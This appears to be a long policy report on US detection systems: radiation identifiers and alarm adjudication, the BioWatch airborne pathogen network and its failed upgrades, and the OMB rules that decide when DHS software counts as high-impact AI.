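Each gamma-emitting isotope has its own pattern of energies. Caesium-137 produces a peak at about 661 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and cobalt-60 produces two, at 1,173 and 1,332 keV. The identifier sorts the gamma rays it detects by energy into a spectrum, which also includes the natural background. Its software then searches a library of known isotopes for the one, or the combination, that best matches the spectrum.

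*Gamma Spectroscopy for First Responders* (2021) describes the usual isotope identifier as a tool for initial screening. Its sodium iodide crystal gives broad peaks, so isotopes with similar energies can look alike. High-purity germanium detectors separate the peaks much better.

Many identifiers display a confidence score with the name. The score measures how well the spectrum fits the library entry, usually on the manufacturer's own scale, so 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80% chance that the name is correct. Like the percentage scores on vehicle scans, it does not account for the base rate, so a high-scoring report of weapons material can still be far more likely a mistake than a real find.

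The software makes more errors on short measurements because random variation can hide a peak or look like one. Suppose a source adds one count per second at a certain energy, where the background averages four. In 20 seconds it adds 20 counts to a background of 80, a rise of 2.2 times the background's standard deviation. If the software checks 50 energy ranges, chance alone will produce a rise that large somewhere in nearly half of all measurements. In 300 seconds the source adds 300 counts to a background of 1,200, a rise of 8.7 standard deviations, and chance would almost never produce one that large. In an example from *Alarm Interdiction and Adjudication*, an identifier recognised cobalt-60 after 300 seconds, with a score of 8, but not after 20 or 60.

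Holding the identifier too close to a strong source causes a different error. When gamma rays arrive faster than the electronics can process them, two may register as one with their combined energy, which creates false peaks. In another of the course's examples, an identifier correctly found natural thorium in a cargo container but also reported four isotopes that were not there. The false results disappeared when the officer measured from further away.

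The course also cites a test of 15 identifier models that produced 1,827 results. It concludes that identifiers often name the wrong isotope and that human analysts are more accurate.

### Calling the specialists

American responders can send a spectrum to Triage, a 24-hour service run by the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Marsh (2019), in *DOE Triage & Field Techniques*, advises calling when an identifier reports weapons material, when its result is inconclusive or makes no sense, or when responders detect unexpected neutrons.

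The responder sends three spectra: one of the suspicious item, one of the local background and one of a known source, which shows whether the identifier is measuring energies correctly. Each of the first two takes at least 300 seconds, and the third should take as long. The analysts also need photographs, distances, neutron readings and a description of anything between the source and the detector.

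Two scientists from the Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia national laboratories are on call, and they send a joint report. They typically start within 10 minutes and answer in 30 to 60 minutes, the same times that NNSA (2008) gave 11 years earlier. A responder who has to make all three measurements first should therefore expect to wait 45 to 75 minutes in total. If the city needs help in person, the Energy Department's field teams normally arrive four to six hours after the call, according to Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Federal Response*.

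Two analysts can catch each other's mistakes, but if the spectrum is poor, both are working from the same bad data. Marsh therefore suggests following up with a 10- to 30-minute measurement on a germanium detector.

*DOE Radiological Triage Program Analyst Open Book Exam 2023* (Mercer, 2023) contains the full qualifying exam for analysts. It has ten questions and a pass mark of 80%. Candidates may use reference works and consult one another. One question is about a garbage truck that a government site turned away after a radiation alarm, probably caused by a medical isotope. The exam tests knowledge under conditions much like those of the job, but it doesn't measure how often analysts are wrong about real alarms.

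NNSA and Marsh do not report the number of requests, so a city cannot judge how long it would wait if several others called at the same time, as they might after a public threat.

### Who may dismiss an alarm, and when to evacuate

A police force has to decide in advance which alarms an officer can close alone. The rules in *Alarm Interdiction and Adjudication* come down to these:

| What the officer finds | Who can close the alarm | Evidence needed |
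|---|---|---|
| A medical isotope in a person | The officer | The spectrum and the person's account agree |
| An industrial or natural isotope in cargo | The officer | The spectrum and the shipping documents agree |
| A source that remains unexplained | A supervisor or the responsible national agency | Expert analysis of the spectra |
| Possible weapons material or a confirmed neutron alarm | The responsible national agency, with help from Triage if needed | Further measurements and expert analysis |

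An officer therefore needs a second piece of evidence that agrees with the identifier's answer. This protects against wrong identifications and against a form of the cry-wolf effect, in which an officer whose alarms have nearly all come from patients may start to assume that the next one has too.

Responders may also have to protect the public before anyone has identified the source. The reading alone is enough reason to move people a short distance away, which takes little effort and is very effective. Doubling the distance from a small source cuts the dose rate to a quarter, and moving from one metre to ten cuts it to a hundredth.

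Evacuating a neighbourhood is a harder decision because the evacuation itself can kill people. GAO reports that evacuations after a dirty bomb in a city could cause hundreds of deaths, whereas Sandia studies found that the radiation would cause no immediate deaths.

Let p be the probability that the source is part of a device, q the chance that the device would go off before the specialists answer, B the harm that leaving early would prevent and C the cost of the evacuation. Evacuating before the answer is worthwhile if

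**p × q × B > C**.

Suppose C is $200,000, B is $100 million and q is 10%. The cut-off for p is then 2%. Most unexplained readings have innocent causes, so a reading on its own would rarely reach that level, and the police would keep people back and wait. If they also find a timer attached to the source, p is far above 2% and they should evacuate at once.

### Fifteen months at Virginia traffic lights

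The number of alarms a city should expect depends on how much radioactive material moves through its streets. Hoteling and colleagues measured this using 19 sodium iodide detectors mounted on traffic signals in Northern Virginia for 443 days between July 2018 and October 2019. An algorithm compared each detector's readings with its usual background and flagged anything unusual.

Analysts reviewed all 7,967 anomalies from the first 30 days by hand. About 40% were sudden drops in the count caused by instrument faults. The analysts discarded these and the cases they could not agree on, which left 3,555 labelled examples to train a classifier. Technetium-99m accounted for about 60% of these examples.

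The classifier had 11 categories, including one for rain, which washes natural radioactivity out of the air. Seven of the categories together made up less than 3% of the examples. The researchers split the examples in each category between training and testing. To stop the common isotopes from dominating, they then added randomly varied copies until each half of each category had 300 examples. Several standard methods classified about 80% of the test spectra correctly, and the best reached 82%.

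That figure gives every category equal weight. Accuracy on real traffic could be higher, because most anomalies belong to a few common categories. The test was weak for rare categories. One had only four real examples, so all 300 of its test spectra were variations on two measurements.

The researchers then combined four models and tested the result by driving known sources past the detectors. The combined model identified iodine-131 on every pass, though those signals were unusually strong. It also did well on technetium-99m, even with weak signals, but made some mistakes on the weakest caesium-137 signals. It misidentified cobalt-60 every time, usually as rain, because the first month's data had included no cobalt-60 and the model had no category for it. A classifier for security work therefore needs a way to report that a spectrum matches none of its categories.

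After removing faults and setting aside the first month, the researchers had 48,974 anomalies. They estimated a rate of nearly seven per detector per day. About 90% of the anomalies fell into four categories: technetium-99m, caesium-137, fluorine-18 and iodine-131. The model gave about two-thirds of the anomalies a probability above 0.95. That probability is the share of the model's decision trees that produced that classification, and the researchers had not checked it against actual accuracy.

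Half-lives partly explain the mix of isotopes behind the medical anomalies. Iodine-131 accounts for only 0.34% of medical procedures with radioactive materials, but it caused 9.2% of the medical anomalies. If the chance of passing a detector is proportional to the effective half-life, there should be about 17 iodine anomalies for every 100 from technetium, and there were 14. By the same calculation, there should be one for fluorine-18, but there were 26. Hoteling and colleagues suggest that local factors may explain such differences, since one of the detectors stood near a clinic that used these medicines.

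At seven anomalies per detector per day, the 19 detectors would produce about 130 alarms a day. Stopping a vehicle for 15 minutes after each alarm would take more than 30 hours of police time a day. Ignoring the four common categories would leave fewer than one alarm per detector per day, but one of the four is caesium-137, which the Houston officer found.

### SIGMA and networks of detectors

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the SIGMA programme in 2014 to link large numbers of cheap radiation detectors through smartphones. In a 2016 test, volunteers carried about 1,000 of its pocket detectors around Washington.

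A network can reduce false alarms by requiring several detectors to go off before it sends an alert. Suppose a vehicle passes three detectors, each with a 1% chance of a statistical false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real source. If the network alerts the police only when at least two go off, the false alarm rate drops to 0.03% and the detection rate rises to 90%.

As with repeated scans of cargo, requiring detectors to agree filters out random errors but not alarms caused by patients, who can set off every detector they pass. Reducing those alarms requires detectors that can identify the isotope. A network of detectors can also be used to map harmless fixed sources, such as a granite building that sets off every detector carried past it. The Houston officer used location for the opposite purpose when he noticed that his alerts kept coming from one place.

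The Washington test was large enough to show that a network can collect data from many moving detectors. To measure how much linking the detectors reduces false positives, an evaluator would need to count alarms on the same routes with the detectors linked and unlinked.

Software can also make better use of each detector's readings over time. *Machine Learning for Applied Nuclear Physics* (Salathe, 2022) describes a competition to find radioactive sources in simulated drives through a city, where changing background radiation was the main difficulty. Salathe's laboratory won the contest among national laboratories but came 13th in the public one, behind algorithms that tracked how the signal changed during each drive. His group also combines detectors with cameras or laser scanners. The software follows passing objects and identifies the one whose movement best matches the rise and fall in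 radiation, which could help police stop the right car.

### Securing the Cities

The Houston officer's detector came from Securing the Cities, a DHS programme that pays for detectors and training for local agencies. It began in the New York area in 2007 and has grown to 13 regions, which had received about $300 million by the end of fiscal year 2023. Some regional officials told GAO that police departments were reluctant to prioritise the programme, partly because radiation alarms had rarely led directly to arrests.

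DHS has struggled to show what the money achieves. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) found that DHS did not collect the data needed to assess how well cities met their performance measures or how they did in drills simulating a threat. DHS had acted on GAO's recommendations by 2021, but in its own 2022 assessment it found the information on the eight newest regions too incomplete to evaluate them.

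It adopted new measures in June 2023. When GAO interviewed the regions that autumn, officials in nearly all of them were unfamiliar with the new plan. GAO's examples of the new measures track preparation: the share of officers trained, the share who demonstrate their skills in drills and the share of regions that reach the programme's final phase within six years. A region could measure detection more directly by sending people with harmless test sources past officers who had not been warned, and recording how many sources the officers found and how they handled each alarm.

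GAO reports that by November 2024 DHS had introduced a checklist to improve the regions' quarterly reports. Formal assessments were due to begin in fiscal year 2025 under DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office.

Congress has since broken up that office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, the appropriations act for fiscal year 2026 moved Securing the Cities to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, with $34 million. The administration's request for 2027 does not reflect the move and would put such programmes in the proposed new office at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If Congress agrees, this would be the programme's third parent agency in about two years.

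## BioWatch and the response to airborne pathogen alarms

BioWatch, the network that samples the air of American cities for biological weapons, takes 12 to 36 hours to produce an alarm, whereas a police officer's radiation detector reacts within seconds. By the time BioWatch raises an alarm, people have already inhaled any pathogen its filters caught. The alarm could still save lives, because a released pathogen causes no immediate symptoms. Without an alarm, doctors might not notice an attack until patients fell ill, when the best time to treat them may have passed.

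DHS started BioWatch in 2003, two years after anthrax spores sent through the mail infected 22 people, five of whom died. It adapted equipment from other air monitoring and had samplers running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement. According to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026), the network now has more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas and covers roughly a third of the US population.

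### From filter to decision

GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015) gives the time that each step takes before an alarm.

| Step | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Up to 24 hours | A vacuum pump draws air through a filter |
| Collection | Up to 4 hours | A field worker removes the filter and takes it to a public health laboratory |
| Testing | Up to 8 hours | Laboratory staff look for DNA from five biological agents |

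Detection takes 12 hours if a pathogen reaches the filter just before collection and 36 hours if it arrives just after a filter change. The average is 24 hours if an attack is equally likely at any time of day and the steps after collection take the full 12 hours.

The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA in repeated cycles. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one copy into about a billion. Staff first run one test for each agent. If any test is positive, they run several more for that agent, each aimed at a different stretch of its DNA. If these tests are positive too, the laboratory has a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR). A BAR can come from a single sampler.

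BioWatch staff then alert local, state and federal officials. In each area, an advisory committee of public health officials, first responders and others works with the federal programme to decide whether the result indicates a risk to public health and how to respond. The local committee is responsible for that decision, so BioWatch is decision support in the same sense as a cargo risk score.

Evacuation does little to help people who breathed the air a day earlier, although officials may still need to keep others out of a contaminated building. The harder decision is whether to give preventive medicine to many people who feel well.

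### A correct match that is not an attack

From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch produced 149 BARs, about 12 a year. GAO reports that none of them was linked to an attack or a threat to public health. Some of the agents BioWatch tests for occur naturally in many parts of the United States, and natural organisms have set off BARs.

DHS has defended such results as accurate detections because the laboratory correctly found the genetic material it was looking for. Critics call them false alarms because there had been no attack, and both descriptions can be true of the same result.

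| What left DNA on the filter | Did the tests find their target DNA? | Is the named pathogen present? | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen released by an attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same pathogen, living naturally in the area | Yes | Yes | No |
| A harmless relative with the same stretches of DNA | Yes | No | No |

DHS's defence is strongest for the second row, where the laboratory has made no mistake. It is weaker for the third, where the tests have detected the DNA they look for, but in a different organism from the one they are meant to find. Both are nuisance alarms for a committee deciding whether to hand out medicine.

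Testing more stretches of DNA helps prevent alarms caused by relatives of the target pathogen, which are unlikely to share all of those stretches. It doesn't prevent alarms caused by a pathogen that lives in the local soil or animals, because every test for it will be positive. DHS has adjusted the system to reduce false positives, according to GAO, but better laboratory tests cannot show how an organism got into the air.

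BioWatch's false positive rate is extremely low by the usual standards of screening. About 600 samplers with daily collection produce some 219,000 filters a year, or 2.6 million in 12 years. The network was smaller at first, but 149 BARs still amount to fewer than one per 10,000 filters. None of the 149 came from an attack, so the observed positive predictive value for an attack was zero. This result is statistically compatible with a true value of up to about 2%, and the real figure could be far lower.

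### When a committee should act

The cost rule for inspecting containers also applies here, except that the committee can wait for more evidence. Let p be the probability that a BAR comes from an attack, F the cost of treating people needlessly and H the harm that each hour of delay does in a real attack. If further tests would settle the question in t hours, treating people immediately is better when

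p × t × H > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to **p > F / (F + t × H)**.

Suppose that giving antibiotics to a million people costs $50 million, including staff time and side effects, and that each hour of delay in a real attack causes 20 deaths, valued at $5 million each, so H is $100 million. If further tests take 12 hours, the cut-off is $50 million divided by $1.25 billion, or 4%. Based on past experience, the probability of an attack after a single BAR is at most about 2%, which is below the cut-off, so the committee should wait and gather evidence.

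Several kinds of evidence could raise the probability:

- Other samplers downwind are also positive, or the amount of DNA is far above what the area normally produces.
- The organism is alive. PCR also detects DNA from dead organisms, so a positive result cannot show that anyone is at risk of infection.
- Patients have matching symptoms.
- Police or intelligence agencies know of a threat.

If the probability of an attack after one BAR is 1%, evidence that is 20 times as common in attacks as in natural events raises it to about 17%, well above the cut-off. The committee has to judge that ratio carefully, because a dust storm could carry a soil organism to several neighbouring samplers, making a second positive result much weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. Local records of past BARs help because they show which organisms turn up naturally, where and at what time of year.

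The cut-off also depends on the action. Collecting extra samples and asking hospitals to watch for certain symptoms require very few resources, so a committee can justify both after any BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR).

### Whether BioWatch would detect an attack

DHS cannot release live pathogens in a city to see whether the samplers detect them, so it has had to rely on tests in laboratory chambers and on simulants, which are harmless organisms or killed pathogens used in place of live ones.

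DHS officials told GAO that BioWatch can detect catastrophic attacks, which they defined as attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO found that the department lacked reliable information to support that claim. DHS had commissioned four key tests of the equipment but had never specified how well the equipment must perform to detect an attack of that size, so nobody could tell whether the results were good enough. Officials pointed to computer models of attacks, but DHS had not combined those models with the test results.

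Deciding how to improve the network requires both modeling and chamber tests, as an invented example shows. Suppose modeling shows that the cloud would pass over at least one sampler in 60% of large attacks, and chamber tests show that a sampler and its laboratory detect the pathogen 90% of the time when it is present. The network would then detect 54% of large attacks. A perfect laboratory would raise this to at most 60%, so DHS might gain more by buying more samplers.

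The 90% figure is itself uncertain. Pathogen particles have to land on the filter and survive the rest of the sampling period, and staff then have to wash them off and extract their DNA. If three of these steps each lose half the material, only an eighth remains for PCR. Smoke, dust, humidity and sunlight can change these losses, and test chambers reproduce these conditions poorly. GAO considered outdoor tests with killed relatives of the pathogens to be the most realistic option.

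GAO recommended in 2015 that DHS establish what the existing system could do before paying for upgrades, and DHS generally agreed. The performance measures in the 2026 grant notice cover the local agencies' field work, including the share of time that samplers are running, the share of operators who are trained and the share of filters that reach the laboratory on schedule. These are sensible measures of filter collection, but a network could score 100% on all of them and still miss most attacks.

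### Gen-3: a laboratory in a box

DHS began working on a faster system the same year it launched BioWatch. The planned third-generation device, Gen-3, would collect air, test it every four to six hours and send the results to officials electronically. DHS expected to save money on daily filter collection and laboratory work. DHS also hoped to protect places such as transport hubs, where an answer within six hours would be much more useful than one after a day and a half.

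Five companies responded to a request for proposals in 2008, and DHS gave contracts to two. Testing ran from May 2010 to June 2011. One device, M-BAND, failed to meet the requirements in one of its two rounds of tests, so it did not complete the remaining tests. The other, the Next Gen Automated Detection System, went through every stage, including tests of its air sampler and its analyser, tests of the whole device in a chamber, and a field trial in one BioWatch area. These tests still could not show that the device would detect the five agents in a real city.

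In 2012 GAO advised DHS to reconsider whether it needed Gen-3 and to compare the alternatives before going further. DHS commissioned that comparison, concluded that Gen-3's advantages did not justify the cost of replacing all the equipment, and cancelled the system in April 2014.

GAO later compared the tests with its list of good practices for developing threat detectors and found that DHS had only partly followed those practices. One is to deliberately look for conditions in which a device fails, so that developers find problems early. DHS had done some of this, but GAO wanted more rigorous methods for predicting how a device would perform in different surroundings. GAO counted Gen-3 among several DHS projects that, like the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, ran into trouble in testing after an attempt to deploy quickly.

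Automatic testing also creates more opportunities for error. A device that tests the air every four hours runs six tests a day, while the present system runs one. If DHS wants no more chance errors each year than it has now, each test can have at most a sixth of the present error rate. Natural organisms pose a different problem because one that stays in the air all day could set off six alarms in a row. Officials would need a rule for treating these alarms as one event, or they might take the later ones as confirmation of the first.

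GAO asked experts whether a newer device could work. They considered PCR the most mature technology for automatic detection, so a new device would probably have the same trouble with natural organisms as the laboratories do.

### Biological Detection for the 21st Century

DHS next planned to use sensors that monitor the air continuously. Defense Daily's *DHS Counter WMD Chief Plans To Replace BioWatch With Nationwide Sensor Network* reported the plan when James McDonnell led CWMD, the DHS office that ran BioWatch. The project became Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21).

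GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021) describes a combination of particle sensors, software, air collectors and portable screening devices. The sensors would respond to biological material in the air without identifying the organism. An anomaly detection algorithm would learn what each sensor normally records and flag unusual readings. Responders could then test a sample on the spot.

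The algorithm was essential because the sensors could not reliably distinguish a biological agent from pollen, soil or diesel exhaust, which can all produce signals in the same range. An alarm with a simple threshold low enough to catch an attack might go off whenever a lorry idled next to the sensor. Software could learn that the signal rises every weekday at rush hour, or every April, and raise an alarm only when the rise was unusual for that place and time.

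The software could also flag harmless but unusual events, such as building work or a nearby fire, just as port screening software could flag new kinds of cargo. Checking an alarm is harder in a city, because port inspectors can open the container and look.

The number of readings makes the task even harder. Suppose that 600 sensors each take one reading a minute and the software wrongly flags one reading in a million. Each sensor would raise a false alarm about once every two years, but the network would raise about 315 a year, compared with 12 BARs. At one error in 100,000 readings, the network would raise more than 3,000 a year.

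Programme officials told GAO that the algorithm could reduce false alarms. GAO said it was too early to know, because nobody had developed and used such algorithms to detect biological agents in a civilian city. DHS had not yet chosen the technologies. GAO also found that DHS's guide to assessing technology readiness lacked detail on how to keep the assessments independent, and DHS agreed to fix this.

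DHS later paused its program to replace BioWatch. According to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*, the department's under secretary for management ordered the pause in June, until an assessment of the system's capabilities was complete. Gary Rasicot, the acting head of CWMD, told a Senate panel about it the following month.

The filters remain in use in 2026, but DHS is still pursuing the software. Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026) describes a competition for AI-assisted algorithms that identify biological threats in complex environmental data, with prizes of up to $999,990 and a deadline of 14 October 2026. A competition lets DHS compare many approaches before it buys any equipment. The results will be most useful if the test data include samples of ordinary air from several cities.

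### Hours gained and confidence lost

A faster alarm saves time only if officials are willing to act on it. GAO found in 2015 that the benefits of automatic detection depended on how quickly people responded, which DHS largely could not control.

The table shows what happens if a committee requires a laboratory test before it trusts a faster system. The table assumes the full 12 hours for collection and testing. No row includes the additional time needed to reach a decision and hand out medicine.

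| System | Longest time to first alarm | Laboratory check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present BioWatch | 36 hours | Already included | 36 hours |
| Automatic device, trusted at once | 6 hours | None | 6 hours |
| Automatic device, then laboratory | 6 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| Particle sensor, then laboratory | A few minutes | 12 hours | About 12 hours |

The automatic device saves 30 hours if the committee acts on its alarm alone and 18 if it waits for the laboratory check. Skipping the check therefore saves 12 more hours, worth $1.2 billion in a real attack at the earlier figure of $100 million an hour. But if the device raises 12 false alarms a year and the committee treats a million people each time, the needless treatment costs $600 million a year. Skipping the check would pay only if attacks came more often than once every two years. With these numbers, the sensible policy is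 to use the fast alarm to start the laboratory test sooner and to give out medicine only after the result.

The particle sensor does even better under this policy, although it is the least reliable of the three. Frequent false alarms do little harm when the only response is to fetch a filter. At 315 false alarms a year, the network would need about one extra laboratory run a day, compared with the 600 or so filters it already tests. The sensor's weak point is detection. It saves no time when it misses a release, so daily filter tests would have to continue as a backup.

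Some responses, such as shutting off a building's ventilation or moving people out of a station, are useful only within minutes. No laboratory can confirm an alarm that quickly, so officials would have to act on the sensor alone. A station manager might accept the disruption of one false alarm per sensor every two years, but with five a year, staff would probably start to doubt the alarms, as X-ray screeners do when most of theirs are false.

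The value of BioWatch depends on how likely an attack is. BioWatch cost nearly $87 million in fiscal year 2015. If it detects 54% of attacks and gives health officials a 48-hour head start over waiting for patients to appear, it prevents an average of $2.6 billion of harm per attack, assuming the same $100 million for each hour gained. It then pays for itself if the chance of a large attack is at least 3.4% a year, or about one attack every 30 years. With a head start of only 24 hours, the break-even chance doubles. The National Academies concluded in 2011 that both the likelihood and the size of an attack were highly uncertain, and had earlier criticised the methods DHS used to estimate the likelihood.

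### BioWatch in 2026

BioWatch continues even though Congress agreed to dismantle CWMD at the administration's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). Like Securing the Cities, the network moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), where it is part of the Office of Resilience. The local committees remain, and FEMA writes the national guidance on whom to notify and what to do after a BAR and approves changes to sampler locations.

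The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, lists $83.7 million for a "Biological Support Program" at FEMA. This program probably includes BioWatch, and the amount is close to what the network cost in 2015, without adjusting for inflation. In July 2026 DHS offered $35 million to state and local agencies for up to 40 agreements to collect filters and, in some areas, run the laboratory tests. The money cannot be used for research. The agreements are due to run until July 2031, so DHS evidently expects to keep collecting filters by hand for years.

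DHS will replace CWMD's assistant secretary with a coordinator. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, argues that this will reduce the influence of such programmes within the department, though he thinks some of the transfers make sense. FEMA already trains and funds local emergency services, so it may be well placed to help committees rehearse their decisions, but it has less reason to press for better detectors.

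The committees may have value apart from the samplers. A contributor to The Hill recalls Seattle officials saying that BioWatch committees were the only place where the city's public health and public safety leaders met regularly. The contributor credits those relationships with helping the leaders respond quickly to COVID-19, although BioWatch was not designed to detect the virus. This is one person's account, and a city could hold the same meetings without samplers, but officials who have to decide overnight whether to treat a million people will decide better if they already know one another.

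## US federal rules for high-impact AI and their use at Homeland Security

In every system described so far, an official makes the final decision. How much that decision relies on the software's output largely determines whether a federal agency must apply extra safeguards to its AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, set this rule in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum numbered M-25-21. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration but kept most of the earlier safeguards. Agencies, including DHS, had a year to comply.

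### Which uses count as high-impact

AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and similar programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
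- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, such as valuable property and sensitive government information

The software must also count as AI. OMB includes learned models, however simple, and excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, regardless of how serious their errors could be. CBP staff choose the rules and weights that ATS uses to score sea cargo, so the weight set appears to fall outside the memorandum. A model like DATE, which learns from past inspections, would be covered even if it ranked the same shipments for the same officers. Similarly, ERNIE counts as AI, but an alarm threshold that an engineer sets by hand does not.

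OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact. Several are relevant to screening: safety-critical functions of emergency services, enforcement of controls on shipping, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry and, in law enforcement, the detection of weapons. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a system does not meet the definition. The agency must also publish a summary of the reasons, as far as the law allows.

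The memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. By law, that term means systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons, or systems that handle classified information. Looking for bombs does not by itself make a CBP scanner a national security system. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact safeguards.

### The required safeguards

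The table lists OMB's minimum practices and suggests what each could mean for software that flags X-ray images of vehicles.

| Practice | What OMB requires | Possible application to vehicle scans |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world results, and a plan to reduce risks | Measure missed contraband and false alarms on each type of scanner |
| Impact assessment | A written account of purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on rights, with an independent review | Compare the software with officers reading images alone |
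| Monitoring | Periodic testing and human review, where feasible | Retest when traffic or scanners change |
| Operator training | Regular training and assessment specific to the system | Include contraband that the software does not flag |
| Human oversight | Oversight and accountability suited to the use | Let officers search vehicles that raised no alarm |
| Fail-safe | A way to limit serious harm, where practicable | Warn officers when the software stops working |
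| Appeal | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Let a driver contest repeated referrals |
| User feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Let officers report recurring false alarms |

OMB sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. An agency can complete every practice and still use a poor detector, provided an official signs to accept the risk. The independent reviewer works for the same agency but must not have helped develop the system. If a supplier keeps its code secret, the agency can test the software by giving it data and observing the output.

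Oversight does not always require a person to approve each action. OMB accepts that such approval would be impracticable for a safety mechanism that must act immediately, which could include a sensor that shuts off a station's ventilation. Appeals can help people whom screening software wrongly flags, but they do not correct cases where the software misses a weapon, because nobody appeals those.

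A chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable.

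Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards for their high-impact systems or safely stop using those that did not comply. The memorandum governs only agencies' own conduct and creates no rights for the public, so a driver whose car is searched has no legal claim under it.

### Two borderline cases

A learned model might only rank containers for examination. If 500 containers are waiting and officers examine all of them that day, the model's score affects only how long each one waits. If officers have time for only 100, the score largely determines which 400 leave unopened. In the second case, the score is a strong candidate for a principal basis of a decision affecting public safety, even though the software and its output are the same in both.

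DHS could reply that officers can still open any of the other 400. That would be persuasive if records showed that they often did, as ATS targeters sometimes do with low-risk cargo. OMB's general discussion of AI risks includes cases in which software only informs a decision or "silently declines to take an action", which describes a low score well, but that discussion does not expand the definition of high-impact AI.

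In the second case, software raises an alarm on an X-ray image and the driver then goes to secondary inspection. If port rules require a referral after every alarm, the alarm is clearly the principal basis for the referral. If an officer examines the image first, whether the alarm is the principal basis depends on how much it changes the officer's decision.

An agency could measure this by showing officers a sample of flagged images without the software's marks. Suppose officers refer 800 of 1,000 flagged vehicles when they can see the alarms, but would refer only 50 of the same vehicles without them. The alarms account for 750 of the 800 referrals. If officers would refer 700 without the alarms, most of the decisions rest on their own reading of the images. OMB does not require such a test, but it would give agencies evidence on a question they now settle by argument.

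The effect on the driver must also be significant. Taking the car apart would probably meet that test, but a brief check with a dog might not. A later arrest would rest mainly on what the officers found, but they would not have searched without the referral. If the software looks for weapons, OMB's presumption also applies. Software that looks only for drugs might fall outside that category, even if it refers as many drivers for searches.

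### Does human review settle the question?

DHS has often argued that its AI only supports officers' decisions. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), it gave this reason for most of the systems it removed from the presumed high-impact category. DHS argues that the software supplies one piece of information, which an officer checks against others before deciding what to do, so the decision is based on the officer's assessment of all the evidence.

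OMB's text partly supports this. A footnote allows AI to be part of a decision process in a presumed category without its output being a principal basis for the decision. But the text also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so human review alone cannot rule that out. The wording is also "a principal basis", not "the principal basis". Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, written about the same phrase in the earlier memorandum, argues that the output need only be an important factor.

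In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) objects that people cannot judge independently once they have seen the software's answer. Her main example is a surveillance tower that detects people, vehicles and animals near the border and alerts agents. DHS does not class the tower as high-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to an item. Froude replies that the alerts determine where armed agents go, and that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves.

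Froude's point about what the tower does not flag is stronger than her general claim about deference. An agent can look at the camera image and dismiss an alert caused by a cow, but has no reason to look for a person the software ignored. Airport screeners behaved similarly, rejecting many correct alarms but missing many threats that the software had not flagged. DHS has classed some of its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, including Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. Froude therefore goes too far when she writes that the department has declined to give these tools that label.

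DHS has not applied its own argument consistently. CBP's inventory lists *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, a tool that searches for possible threats and suggests matches for an analyst to check. CBP classes the tool as high-impact, even though it says the output is not the sole basis for any decision. The tower also has a human reviewer, so human review cannot be the reason the two systems have different labels.

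The narrow reading is also used outside border security. In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). However, OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening.

Human review also takes staff time, and an Agriculture Department technology official has said that cuts make it "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). CBP faces a similar pressure because it wants to scan more vehicles while cutting the average inspection time (CDO Magazine, 2026, *US Customs and Border Protection Seeks AI Tools*). An officer with only a few seconds for each alarm still makes the formal decision, but has less chance to disagree with the software.

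### The January inventory and the missed deadline

Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. In its January 2026 inventory, DHS listed 205 active uses with these classifications:

| Classification | Active uses |
|---|---|
| High-impact | 51 |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not to be | 46 |
| Not high-impact | 108 |

Law enforcement accounted for 35 of the high-impact uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Many of the 46 uses that DHS removed from the presumed high-impact category belonged to CBP and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which enforces immigration law inside the country.

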